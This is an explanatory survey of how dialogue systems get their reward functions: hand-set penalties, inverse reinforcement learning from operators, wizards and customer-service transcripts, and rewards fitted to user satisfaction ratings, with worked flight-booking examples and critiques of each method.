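# Learning Rewards for Dialogue Systems from Operators and Users, and Where Their Goals Differ

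## What is a dialogue system rewarded for, and who decides?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person by speech or text, usually to complete a task such as booking a flight, finding a restaurant or checking a bank balance. Companies first used these systems mostly in call centres, where they reduced the need for human staff. Siri, Alexa and today's chat assistants are also dialogue systems. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained some dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. The rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, defines what counts as a good conversation, and it is the only thing the system is trained to optimize.

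A programmer can choose the reward values by hand, or a researcher can try to learn them from people. These people may be operators, such as call-centre agents, who already do the job the machine is to learn, or users, who say how the conversation went. But operators recognise speech more accurately than the machine does, and operators, users and the company that owns the system may each want something different. A reward learned from people can therefore be wrong for the machine.

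### One booking, step by step

*A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) traces a request for a flight through a telephone system. Speech recognition turns the sound into a ranked list of possible sentences, each with a confidence score. In the paper's example, the top entry is "Book a flight to Austin", at 0.80, and the next is "Need a flight to Boston", at 0.05. A language understanding component converts each sentence into a dialogue act, a compact code for what the speaker intends, such as flight(to=austin). The dialogue manager, which keeps track of the conversation, uses these codes to choose whether to ask, confirm or answer next. Here it selects confirm(flight(to=austin)), and an output component turns this into words and then into sound: "So you want to fly to Austin, is that right?" If the caller had asked for Boston, they would say no, and the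 cycle would start again.

The policy is the rule that maps the information in the system to its next action. Engineers can write it by hand or have a program learn it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists nearly the same components for task systems in general, and describes a trend towards a single neural network that turns the user's words into a reply. That design still has a policy, though not as a separate component.

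In this call, the machine cannot directly observe the user goal or what the caller actually said. The user goal is what the caller wants from the conversation (a flight to Boston, on some date, in some class), and usually only the caller knows it. A difference between the spoken words and the text the machine received is a speech recognition error. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts this rate at 15% to 30% for conversational speech in places like cars and public spaces. Williams reports that in commercial systems at AT&T, the top guess was right 92.1% of the time for yes/no questions and 77.6% for a city and state. Both sets of figures predate today's recognisers.

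The confidence score does not solve the problem, because wrong guesses sometimes score high and right ones low. Williams reprints a call to a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University in which the caller gave a name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller said "Neither", then gave up and said "Georgia", and the system began to book a flight from Athens. After a restart, the recogniser returned "Hilton Ontario" for "Hamilton, Ontario".

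An extra confirming question might have saved that call, but adding one makes every call longer, including those in which the recogniser was right. An open question ("How may I help you?") can shorten a call, but it draws longer answers, which lead to more errors. Commercial designers settled such trade-offs in a flow chart. Williams estimates that a large design might fill 100 pages and cover perhaps 1,000 situations, a tiny part of what can happen in a call, and says that the designers were often making educated guesses.

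### Decision processes and belief states

The alternative is to treat the conversation as a mathematical problem and compute the policy. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) made the case that dialogue design is an optimisation problem, and that with some added assumptions any dialogue system maps onto a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has five ingredients:

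- a set of states S, for example "destination known, date not yet asked";
- a set of actions A, such as asking for the date or issuing the ticket;
- transition probabilities T, the chance of each next state given the present state and action;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so whatever matters from earlier in the call has to be part of the state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

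E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The objective is the sum of the rewards from all turns, with later rewards counted for less, averaged over the ways the conversation might go. With the discount factor γ at 0.95, a bonus of 20 is worth about 15.5 when it is five turns ahead and about 12 when it is ten turns ahead. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, notes that discounting favours short dialogues, and that 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the user hangs up at any given turn.

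An MDP takes for granted that the machine has the true state, and on the telephone it never does. The partially observable version, the POMDP, adds a set of observations (here, the recogniser's output) and the probability of each observation in each state. In place of a known state it keeps a belief state b, the system's probabilities over what the user wants, given everything heard so far. In full dialogue models the belief also covers what the user last said and what has happened in the call. After each action a and new observation o′, Bayes' rule updates it:

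b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum carries the old probabilities forward according to how conversations tend to develop. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states that explain the new observation well, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one. This lets weak evidence accumulate. If the recogniser returns the same city twice at low confidence, a conventional system with a cut-off discards both results, whereas a belief state gives that city considerable probability.

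Since the true state is uncertain, the reward for an action is uncertain too, and the system works with its expected value:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a)

That is, take the reward the action would earn in each possible state, weight it by the probability of that state, and add up. Williams illustrates the method with a toy booking task whose reward is +10 for printing the correct ticket, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for each question. Put those numbers into the call above. Say that only Austin and Boston are in play and that the belief in Austin stands at 80%. Issuing the Austin ticket at once has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Asking first costs 1 and, if the answer comes through correctly, leads to a certain 10, for a total of 9 (leaving out the discount). So the system should ask. Other numbers give other manners:

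| Wrong ticket | Each question | Issue at once, at 80% belief | Ask, then issue | Worth asking below a belief of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 6 | 9 | 95% |
| −10 | −5 | 6 | 5 | 75% |
| −100 | −1 | −12 | 9 | about 99% |

The caller, the recogniser and the telephone line are the same in all these rows. The same algorithm can produce a brisk system or a fussy one, and the person who set the penalties decided which.

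There is decent evidence that keeping a belief state helps. In Williams's toy task, the POMDP policy beat an MDP policy, and its lead grew as simulated recognition errors became more frequent. Scoring a policy in simulation by the reward it maximises is a lenient test, though, and Paek had already objected that comparing learned and hand-written policies on total reward is unfair, since nobody tuned the hand-written ones to that reward. The 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge, in which members of the public in Pittsburgh phoned for bus times, avoids this problem because it compared success rates. Young and colleagues, some of whom had built one of the entrants, report that the long-refined hand-coded system did slightly better when recognition was good, and that the two POMDP systems held up better when it was poor.

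### Numbers set by hand

By the 2010s the reward had become a convention. In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained a restaurant-finding system with −1 for every turn, plus 20 at the end for success or 0 for failure. The simulations that Young and colleagues describe used the same scale. Steve Young worked on both, so this was one laboratory's habit as much as the field's. On this scale, a successful call of six turns scores 14. A successful call of twenty-five turns scores −5, which is lower than the −3 for a call that fails after three turns, and probably no designer would defend that ordering.

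Basing the reward on success and length has some support. Young and colleagues say that these are typically the most important predictors of user satisfaction. But that finding doesn't establish how much extra length a success is worth, and this trade-off governs how readily a policy will confirm or give up. Su and colleagues state the trade-off they use in one sentence, without a derivation.

Success can be objective or subjective. In an experiment, the researcher gives the user a task and can check whether the system completed it, which is objective success. Subjective success is the user's own report that the system did what they wanted. Real callers have no assigned task, so, as Su and colleagues point out, the knowledge needed to check objective success is unavailable. The usual reward is therefore easiest to compute in the laboratory and with simulated users. Most training took place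 in those settings anyway, since one policy needed around 100,000 dialogues by Young and colleagues' estimate.

In a classic 2006 critique, Paek, of Microsoft Research, called the reward perhaps the most hand-crafted aspect of the method and wrote that it "is almost always set by intuition, not data", even though the method was promoted as a way to replace the designer's intuition with optimisation. He argued that the resulting policy is very sensitive to the reward, and that developers without training in the method will struggle to foresee how the relative sizes of the reward values interact. If a client objects to one odd action several turns into a call, a developer with a flow chart can edit a line of code, but a developer with a learned policy may have to change the reward, the states, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, any of which can alter behaviour elsewhere. Paek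 thought developers without that training might do better to write rules they understand.

Paek also objected that the reward stays the same for every caller. In his example, an airline system begins by penalising every turn. Partway through the call, it becomes clear that the caller is exploring prices for a holiday and does not yet intend to buy. The caller now wants a longer conversation, but the penalty pushes the policy to cut it short. A designer can make the reward depend on the type of user, but this enlarges the state space, and Paek doubted that it would always be feasible.

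Paek ran no experiment and described his judgements as only opinions. Later practice supports his view of the reward fairly well, judging by the round numbers above. Pietquin and Renals had likewise warned in 2002 that the quality of a learned strategy depends on the definition of the optimisation criterion and the accuracy of the simulated environment.

The developer whose intuition sets the reward works for the system's owner, and owners have different goals. Gao and colleagues compare the usual rewards for several kinds of system. For a system that completes tasks, designers reward success and a low number of turns per session. For a social chatbot, they reward engagement, which they measure by a high number of turns per session. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot with more than 660 million users at the time of the survey, was optimised for the expected number of turns, although it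 also had over 230 skills, most of them for answering questions and doing tasks. Gao and colleagues reconcile the two aims by arguing that a useful skill shortens the current session but strengthens the user's attachment in the long run. This gives the owner a reason to want useful skills, but the turn count does not measure whether the user wanted the attachment.

### Three ways to learn from people

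Paek proposed inferring the reward from observations of people in conversation instead of inventing it. Researchers have used people in three ways, and the differences affect what can go wrong.

The most direct approach is imitation learning, which trains a policy to act as a person did in the same situation, without a separately specified reward. Williams thinks this is attractive when the recorded conversations come from someone believed to make optimal choices. His example is the wizard in a Wizard-of-Oz study, an operator who secretly plays the machine, here while seeing the recogniser's output. But he doubts that a wizard could make good use of a whole table of probabilities while a caller waits.

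Inverse reinforcement learning, the method Paek had in mind, uses the same recordings to infer a reward function. It assumes that the operator behaved well under some unknown reward function and searches for one that fits that behaviour. The machine then works out its own policy for that reward, which lets it act differently from the operator when its situation differs. An operator who hears "Boston" clearly will book Boston without checking, and a machine that copies this behaviour will book whatever the recogniser returns. A machine that had correctly inferred the value of a right ticket, a wrong ticket and a question could learn to ask confirming questions that the operator never needed to ask.

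Ratings record what people think of a conversation, not how they would have conducted it. Researchers ask users or other judges to score finished dialogues, then fit a reward function that predicts the scores. No one has to demonstrate the task, but a single score for a whole dialogue does not show which turns affected it.

Developers of today's chat assistants commonly train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote, then fit a reward function to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and train the model further to increase that reward. The judges are often paid workers, so the reward may not reflect the preferences of the people who use the assistant.

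All three methods treat a person as a guide to what the machine should do, but that guidance can mislead for two unrelated reasons. First, the person may perceive more than the machine does. A machine that imitates the person then performs worse because it lacks information the person had, a loss called the imitation gap. A reward inferred from the same behaviour can also be wrong. If the analyst assumes that the operator had only the recogniser's text, an operator who never confirms a destination because they heard it clearly will seem not to mind selling wrong tickets. Second, the person may want something else. An agent whose pay depends on the number of calls per hour has a reason to hurry a caller who is still comparing prices, even if the recogniser never makes a mistake.

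## How is a reward learned from what human operators do?

A company that records its calls has thousands of examples of operators choosing when to ask, confirm or book, but usually no record of their reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which those choices were good. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment*, Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara (2014) credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 2000, and mention simulated driving and helicopter aerobatics among its uses. In those fields, as in a call centre, a skilled person can demonstrate good work far more easily than write a formula for it.

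### From recorded calls to weights

An algorithm cannot search through every conceivable reward, so analysts usually restrict it to weighted sums of features. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a turn, such as whether the operator issued a wrong ticket:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

The analyst picks the features φ (phi), and the algorithm finds the weights w. The reward cannot depend on anything the analyst left out, so some of the manual work that Paek complained about remains.

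This form makes it cheap to compute what a policy would earn. Write μ(π) for the discounted total of each feature that policy π runs up in an average call. The policy's expected reward is then the weights times these totals:

V(π) = w · μ(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

An analyst can estimate μ once for each policy and then try any weights without simulating the calls again. The operator's policy isn't written down, but the analyst can estimate its μ by averaging the features over the recorded calls.

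The flight booking example again has right tickets, wrong tickets and questions as its three features. Suppose the evidence points to one city with 80% probability in half of the calls and with 98% in the other half. The operator, who for now sees the same recogniser output as the machine, asks one question in the doubtful calls and books at once in the clear ones. To simplify the sums, we assume that every question gets a correct answer, nobody asks twice, and future rewards are not discounted.

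| Policy | Right tickets per call | Wrong tickets per call | Questions per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Always book at once | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always ask first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin-based version of the method looks for the weights that put the operator as far as possible ahead of the closest rival:

maximise over w: minᵢ [ w · μ(operator) − w · μ(πᵢ) ], with every weight between −1 and 1

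Without the limit on the weights, doubling them all would double the lead and the search would never end. Nobody can list every rival policy in advance either, so the algorithm builds up the list as it goes:

1. It starts with one arbitrary rival, here "always book at once".
2. It finds the weights that favour the operator most. These are +1 for a right ticket, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a question, because the operator asks more questions than this rival does. The operator's lead is 0.7.
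3. It computes the best policy for those weights. Since questions now earn reward, the best policy is always to ask, which scores 2 against the operator's 1.48.
4. It adds that policy to the list and finds new weights. A question now has a weight of −0.22, and the operator leads both rivals by 0.09.
5. It computes the best policy again. This time it is the operator's own, so the search stops.

If a right ticket is worth 10, the learned reward is −10 for a wrong ticket and −2.2 for a question. The penalty for questions came from the operator's habit of not asking when the city was clear, and no designer entered it.

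### Many rewards fit the same calls

The figure of −2.2 is less exact than it looks. Asking is worthwhile when the penalty for a question is smaller than the chance of an error times the difference in reward between a right and a wrong ticket. That difference is 20 if the rewards are +10 and −10. The operator asked when the chance of an error was 20%, so the penalty must be below 4. The operator did not ask when the chance was 2%, so it must be above 0.4. Every value in between fits the recordings perfectly, and if the reward for a wrong ticket is −100 instead, the range becomes 2.2 to 22.

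| Right ticket | Wrong ticket | Each question | Best at 80% belief | Best at 98% belief | Best at 90% belief (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −1 | ask | book | ask |
| 10 | −10 | −3 | ask | book | book |
| 10 | −100 | −5 | ask | book | ask |
| 10 | −100 | −20 | ask | book | book |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either | either | either |

The last row is a reward of zero everywhere. Under it every policy earns the same total, so every policy, including the operator's, is optimal. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara call the problem ill-posed because potentially infinitely many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Multiplying a whole row by any positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

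The margin rule excludes the zero reward, under which the operator's actions score no higher than the alternatives. Of the remaining rewards, it selects the one that puts the switch from asking to booking at a belief of 89%, halfway between the recorded calls at 80% and 98%. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but the operator's real threshold could be anywhere between those two values. Narrowing the range would take recordings of calls at beliefs in between, such as 85% or 90%, rather than more at 80% and 98%.

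None of this causes harm in the recorded situations, where the first four rows lead to the same behaviour. But the rewards disagree in some situations the operator never faced, and those are where the machine needs an inferred reward.

### An operator who sometimes errs

Real operators are inconsistent. They get tired, and two of them may handle the same call differently. A second version of the method treats the operator as noisily rational, which means that better actions are more probable but none is certain:

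P(a | s, R) = exp(α · Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σₐ′ exp(α · Q\*(s, a′; R))

Q\* is the total reward that someone can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. The number α (alpha) stands for the analyst's confidence in the operator. At zero the operator picks at random, and as α grows the operator almost always picks the best action. Bayes' rule then turns the recorded choices into probabilities for each candidate reward:

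P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the analyst found each reward before seeing the recorded choices. The product measures how well that reward predicts all of those choices.

In a doubtful call in the booking example, a reward of −10 for a wrong ticket and −1 for a question makes asking worth 9 and booking worth 6. With α = 0.85, the formula then gives asking a probability of 93%, compared with 50% under the zero reward. The probability that the operator asks in all of ten doubtful calls is about 0.47 under the first reward and about 0.001 under the zero reward. A short run of consistent behaviour is therefore enough to make the zero reward very unlikely.

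Other ambiguities remain. Doubling the rewards and halving α predicts exactly the same choices, so the recordings cannot distinguish a careful operator with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. The analyst has to assume either a value for α or a scale for the rewards. However, this version returns a probability distribution over rewards, while the margin version returns a single set of weights and does not show how many others would also have fit the recordings.

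### Wizards in a factory game

Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara used the Bayesian version for the characters in Mission Plastechnologie, a French-language game that promotes careers in the plastics industry. The player has to build a joystick to free an uncle from a video game, and walks through a factory asking staff for information. The usual reward for quick success would suit this game badly because some topics are optional and players may chat with the characters for fun. The two researchers add that even a good tutor would find it hard to write down a formula for good tutoring.

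Seven people played the characters as wizards in 1,250 typed conversations containing 6,845 wizard turns. They read exactly what the players typed, so there were no speech recognition errors. The learner had less information than the wizards, because its state included only the last goal each side had raised, the character's last general move, whether the player had asked for help, and whether someone had said goodbye. Depending on the dialogue, there were between 32 and 432 states and between 6 and 11 actions.

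The algorithm gives each state its own reward, between −6 and 6. At each step, it changes one of these values slightly, solves the decision process again, and keeps the change if the wizards' choices become more probable, and sometimes even if they do not. The researchers ran up to 2,000 steps for each of the game's twelve dialogues. They set α to 0.85, based on how often the experts agreed with one another when labelling the data.

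The paper gives the probability of the recordings as exp(α · ΣQ\*) divided by a constant Z, and the researchers drop Z when they compare two rewards. This step is questionable because it is valid only if Z is the same for both. If Z differs, dropping it favours rewards that are high everywhere, because adding the same amount to every reward value increases every Q\* without making the wizards' choices any better than the alternatives.

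Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara evaluated the learned policy by measuring how often it chose a different action from the wizard's, a share they called the policy loss. They compared it with two baselines, one using random rewards and one rewarding each state according to how often the wizards had visited it. The learned reward gave a lower loss than both baselines in 8 of the 12 dialogues. Its loss ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. Its unweighted average over the 12 dialogues was about 0.75, compared with about 0.83 for each baseline.

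These results are weak. Even in its best dialogue, the policy chose a different action from the wizard in nearly two turns out of three, while choosing at random among 6 to 11 actions would give a loss of 0.83 to 0.91. The evaluation also used the same recorded choices from which the algorithm had inferred the reward, which should make the policy look better than it is. In the three dialogues with the most states, the learned reward did no better than the visit counts, and the largest of these dialogues took about seven days to compute.

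The transcripts are more encouraging in places, as the learned characters usually gave information when the player asked for it and help when the player needed it. But they also repeated themselves and usually failed to end the conversation. A likely cause is that the state records only the last topic, so the policy cannot tell whether it covered another topic earlier or whether anything remains to discuss. A wizard could check both by scrolling up. The researchers planned to test the system with players later, so the study does not show whether players would enjoy talking to these characters.

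### When the learner has only a belief

In a spoken system the learner has only a belief state, and this changes the method in three places. The features become averages weighted by the belief, just as the reward did in the original booking example:

φ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · φ(s, a)

The analyst also has to infer what the expert believed at each turn by applying Bayes' rule to the recorded actions and observations. This assumes that the expert's evidence was the recogniser's output, which is false for an operator who heard the caller.

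Finding a new best policy in every round takes the most computation. Solving a POMDP is much harder than solving an MDP, and a policy that differs from the expert's soon leads to beliefs the expert never held, which the recordings don't cover. One shortcut treats the expert's beliefs as ordinary states and estimates the chance of moving from one to another. Another describes each new belief as a mixture of the expert's beliefs and gives it the same mixture of their values.

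Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*, inferred a reward from Wizard-of-Oz dialogues in this setting. Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2012), in *An Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Domains*, recovered beliefs from the expert's recorded dialogues and maximised the sum of the expert's leads over all rivals:

maximise over w: Σᵢ [ w · μ(expert) − w · μ(πᵢ) ]

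Maximising the sum of the leads can narrow down the reward less than maximising the smallest lead. In the booking example, the two leads add up to 0.18 whatever the penalty for asking a question, so the sum alone cannot determine that penalty.

Their application was SmartWheeler, a wheelchair project that researchers at McGill University in Montreal began in 2006 to help people with disabilities control a chair by spoken commands as well as joystick. *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare* (Chinaei and Chaib-draa, 2014) describes eight recorded dialogues with healthy users and nine with elderly target users. The recordings contain 2,853 user utterances but only 422 distinct words. The word error rate was 13.9% for the healthy users and 18.5% for the target users. In one exchange, the user said "turn right a little", the speech recogniser returned "10 writer little", and the chair asked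 the user to repeat the command.

Nobody had labelled what the users wanted, so Chinaei and Chaib-draa used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. The variant they used also takes the preceding utterance into account. It produced eleven intents, such as "turn right a little", "go through the door" and "stop". For the garbled command, it gave "turn right a little" a probability of 90%, largely because the user had just asked to turn right. The chair had 24 possible actions, including the request to repeat, but most of the rarer commands did not occur often enough to form their own intents.

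To define the reward, the researchers represented each intent by its most probable word. This gave nine keywords, because two pairs of intents each shared a keyword. They used each combination of keyword and action as a feature, for 216 features in total. This reward can assign a value to "turning right when the user's intent involves the word *right*", but it cannot distinguish between two intents with the same keyword.

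Chinaei and Chaib-draa used the optimal strategy in their own model as the expert, rather than a person. For each of the eleven intents, this strategy carries out the matching command. The experiment used the fully observable version of the problem, in which the user's intent is known with certainty. Inverse reinforcement learning found a reward whose best policy agreed with the expert in all eleven cases. The paper does not compare the algorithm with other methods or report a trial with users, and it leaves the strategies of human caregivers to future work.

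A perfect score on eleven cases shows that the algorithm can recover a rule the researchers already had. But the learned reward doesn't always clearly favor the correct action. The intents "turn right a little" and "follow the right wall" share the keyword *right*, and for both intents the reward is about 1.0 for either action. The best policy still picks the correct one, so either a difference too small to print or the consequences in later turns must break the tie. A wheelchair user would want the reward to favor the correct action more strongly.

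The learned reward is 0 for asking the user to repeat, whatever the intent, and also 0 for driving forward when the user has said "stop". An expert that always knows the intent never has to ask and never makes a mistake, so its behaviour can't show that a wrong movement is worse than a question. If a real chair assigns a 30% probability to "turn right a little", the immediate expected reward is 0.3 for turning and 0 for asking. The learned reward is adequate for the expert it was learned from, but it could be dangerous in a chair that misrecognises one word in six.

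*Building Dialogue POMDPs from Expert Dialogues* (Chinaei and Chaib-draa, 2016) gives one method that learns the states, transitions, observations and finally the reward from unlabelled, noisy conversations. This removes much of the hand labelling, but an error in the intents passes into the reward, because the features come from the intents.

### Customer service

Wizards and computed experts stand in for professional operators, and customer service employs many of them. In *Customer care dialog management, an inverse reinforcement learning approach*, Perez, Dent and Bouchard (2014) argued for using inverse reinforcement learning in this field. By then, assistants such as Siri and Cortana were popular, and automated systems could handle hotel reservations and a few banking functions, but not troubleshooting. Many systems still followed deterministic designs with a fixed set of tasks. Inferring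 a reward is appealing for troubleshooting because someone diagnosing a broken router over the phone weighs dozens of possible questions against the customer's patience, and no designer has a table of those trade-offs.

*End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient* (2017) makes a similar case for live chat. It proposes to treat human agents' messages as actions of a near-optimal policy, since agents train for weeks before they may handle customers alone. Companies hold large stores of chat transcripts, and the paper uses these to train a system with a new reward function and no live users. The weeks of training are decent evidence that agents are competent, but "near-optimal" is a stronger claim because it depends on a standard, which is set by the company that trains them.

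It is also hard in practice to tell whether the operator's behaviour beats the alternatives, because the algorithm has to work out what would have happened under them, including after actions that no operator took. Li, He and Williams point out in *Temporal Supervised Learning for Inferring a Dialog Policy from Example Conversations* that earlier work on dialogue assumed the learner could try such actions. Commercial providers, however, are reluctant to let it experiment on paying customers. The factory-game study used a smoothing rule instead. If the wizards had never waited for a player's reply in some state, the rule made every possible next state equally probable, which amounts to a guess.

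Simulated callers are one way around this, but they require a model of how users behave. *User Simulation in Dialogue Systems using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the method to users, treating building a simulator as a problem of imitating them. A system can then try unusual actions any number of times, though it learns only how the simulator responds.

Li and colleagues chose to do without the hidden reward. Their substitute is the share of experts who would take the same action, minus one:

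Rₑ(s, a) = Pₑ(a | s) − 1

If every expert confirms in a given state, confirming scores 0 and any other action scores −1. If they split evenly between two actions, each scores −0.5. The system then maximises the discounted sum of these scores over the rest of the conversation. With a discount factor of zero, it simply imitates the experts one turn at a time. With a higher factor, the policy steers towards states where the experts agree and away from states where they choose different actions or have left no examples. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this method can lose. If the experts come within ε₁ of the best possible total on the hidden reward, and the learned policy comes within ε₂ of the best possible agreement score, the learned policy loses at most ε₁ + ε₂ · A, where A is the most reward that one bad action can lose.

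Li and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated calendar assistant, using fifteen hand-written policies as the experts. The system's interpretations of about half of the user inputs contained errors. The experts based their decisions on the system's own record of the conversation, including these errors, and the learner received a simplified version of that record. Two experts drawn at random agreed on the best action in only 22% of turns, partly because there could be thousands of actions to choose from. In these simulations, the new method substantially outperformed ordinary imitation even though it matched the experts' individual choices less often. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the high policy losses in the factory game, which were based on turn-by-turn agreement. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning, because they considered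 it infeasible to infer a reward in their setting, and they did not test it with real users.

Their method avoids the ambiguity of inferred rewards, but a high score means only that an action is what the experts would have done, whatever their reasons. The score therefore cannot be used to justify an extra question that only the machine needs to ask. Later researchers trained a classifier to tell human turns from machine turns and used its output as the reward. This also rewards the machine for resembling the operator.

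## How is a reward learned from users' ratings?

Users can rate a conversation even if they couldn't conduct one themselves. Suppose callers give low ratings to calls that end with a wrong ticket. A reward fitted to those ratings can favour asking callers to confirm, even if no operator in the recordings ever did so. Ratings let the developer learn from bad conversations as well as good ones, but users may rate carelessly or not know what went wrong.

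### A formula for satisfaction

PARADISE, a method that Marilyn Walker and colleagues published in 1997, predicts a user's satisfaction from measurements of the conversation. It assumes that satisfaction goes up when the task succeeds and down with whatever the conversation costs the user:

performance = α · N(success) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The costs cᵢ cover efficiency, such as the number of turns, and quality, such as how often the user had to repeat something. N puts every measurement on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable. To find α and the weights w, the researcher asks users to fill in a satisfaction questionnaire after each conversation, then uses linear regression to fit the formula's predictions to the questionnaire scores. The formula can then score new conversations without a questionnaire.

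Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used the method on ELVIS, a system of the late 1990s that let people check their email by telephone. Seventy-three people made three calls each, and the regression gave this result:

performance = 0.27 · success + 0.54 · recognition − 0.09 · interruptions + 0.15 · rejections

Success here means that the user reported completing the task. Recognition measures how much of the user's meaning the system understood. Interruptions are the share of utterances in which the user talked over the system, and rejections are the share in which the system replied that it had not understood.

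The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction in the calls used to fit it and 38% in calls that Walker held back. It includes neither the number of turns nor the elapsed time, although Young and colleagues name length as one of the two usual predictors of satisfaction. The sign on rejections is also odd, since it implies that callers liked to hear that the system had not understood them. This is probably because Walker also used rejections to compute the recognition score, and a regression can assign strange weights to measurements that overlap. The odd sign does little harm to predictions, but it gives a policy trained on the formula a small incentive to reject what callers say.

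*Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) cites Lars Bo Larsen's objection that a linear function of success and costs has no theoretical or experimental grounding. In a linear formula, each item adds the same amount whatever the others are, so good recognition is worth as much in a call that ends with the wrong ticket as in one that ends with the right one, and enough of it can make up for the wrong ticket. Walker's held-back calls provide some experimental support for the formula, but only for calls like those in the sample, and a policy that maximises the formula may produce calls unlike any of them.

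Walker gave each call a reward equal to its formula value at the end, and zero for every earlier turn. During training, ELVIS chose at random among different ways to lead the conversation, summarise a mailbox and read out messages. Under the learned policy, ELVIS asked for one item at a time instead of letting the caller lead, and began reading the first matching message without being asked. Six new users then made 18 calls with this policy fixed. Their average satisfaction was 31.7 out of 40, compared with 27.5 in training (p = 0.047).

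The calls also became longer, from 20.0 to 25.8 user turns, though training calls in which ELVIS happened to take the lead already averaged 28.9. Users reported success in 85% of calls in training and 94% in the test. Under the common reward of −1 per turn and 20 for success, the random policy would have scored about −3 and the learned one about −7, so the version that users liked less would have scored higher. But six users are very few, and a random policy is easy to beat.

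Walker notes that callers could complete the tasks with any of the strategies, so a reward based on completion alone would not have differed between them. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) nonetheless based its reward on completion. Its system, NJFun, was a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. At the end of each call, NJFun asked the caller to say "good", "so-so" or "bad", which the researchers scored as 1, 0 and −1. A web survey then asked whether the place had been easy to find, whether the caller had known what to say, whether NJFun had understood, and whether the caller would use it regularly. None of these answers were used in the reward, which was 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the assigned task, and −1 otherwise.

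After 311 training calls, the learned policy raised the completion rate from 52% to 64% in 124 test calls by new callers (p = 0.059). The subjective measures did not change significantly. The average of the good, so-so and bad answers went from 0.18 to 0.11, and willingness to use the system again went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Singh and colleagues also noticed fewer very high and very low marks, and could not explain why. At least in an experiment of this size, completing more tasks apparently did not make callers noticeably happier, possibly because they were AT&T employees doing assigned tasks and did not need the information themselves.

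### From one score to a reward for every turn

Both experiments gave the whole reward at the end of the call. If a twenty-turn call gets 4 out of 10, the learner has to compare it with many other calls to find out which turns lowered the score, and every rated call costs money. The two algorithms that El Asri and colleagues proposed in 2012 divide the score among the turns.

The first begins by valuing states. The value V(s) of a state is, apart from an adjustment for discounting, the average score of the calls that passed through it. Each step then earns the change in value that it brings:

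R(s, s′) = γ · V(s′) − V(s)

The first step also earns V(s₀), the value of the opening state. Suppose that calls to the flight system are rated 6 out of 10 on average, calls in which the caller has confirmed the city average 8, and calls in which the caller has had to start again average 3. Without the discount, going straight from the opening to a confirmed city earns 2, and going from the opening to a restart earns −3. The learner receives these rewards immediately instead of at the end of the call.

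The intermediate rewards cancel, so apart from discounting, a call's total depends only on the state in which it ends. A call that goes from the opening (6) to a restart (−3) and then to a confirmed city (+5) totals 8, the same as one that reaches the confirmed city directly (6 + 2). This is partly intentional, because Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding differences of this form to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and that a good choice of V can speed up learning. But here the differences are nearly the whole reward, so if the final state does not distinguish good calls from bad ones, the algorithm has no useful signal to pass back to the earlier turns.

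The second algorithm skips the states and values the steps directly. It gives each kind of step a weight and looks for the weights whose total over each call comes closest to the score that the call received:

minimise over w: Σᵢ [ w · Φ(Dᵢ) − Pᵢ ]²

Pᵢ is the score of dialogue Dᵢ, and Φ(Dᵢ) counts how often each kind of step occurred in it, with later steps counting for less. This is a linear regression like PARADISE's, with steps in place of success and costs. It can't separate the values of steps that always occur together. If every confirmation leads straight to a booking, the scores determine roughly what the two are worth together, but the division between them is arbitrary. The researchers had this problem in their own system and had to add a penalty on large weights to get a unique answer.

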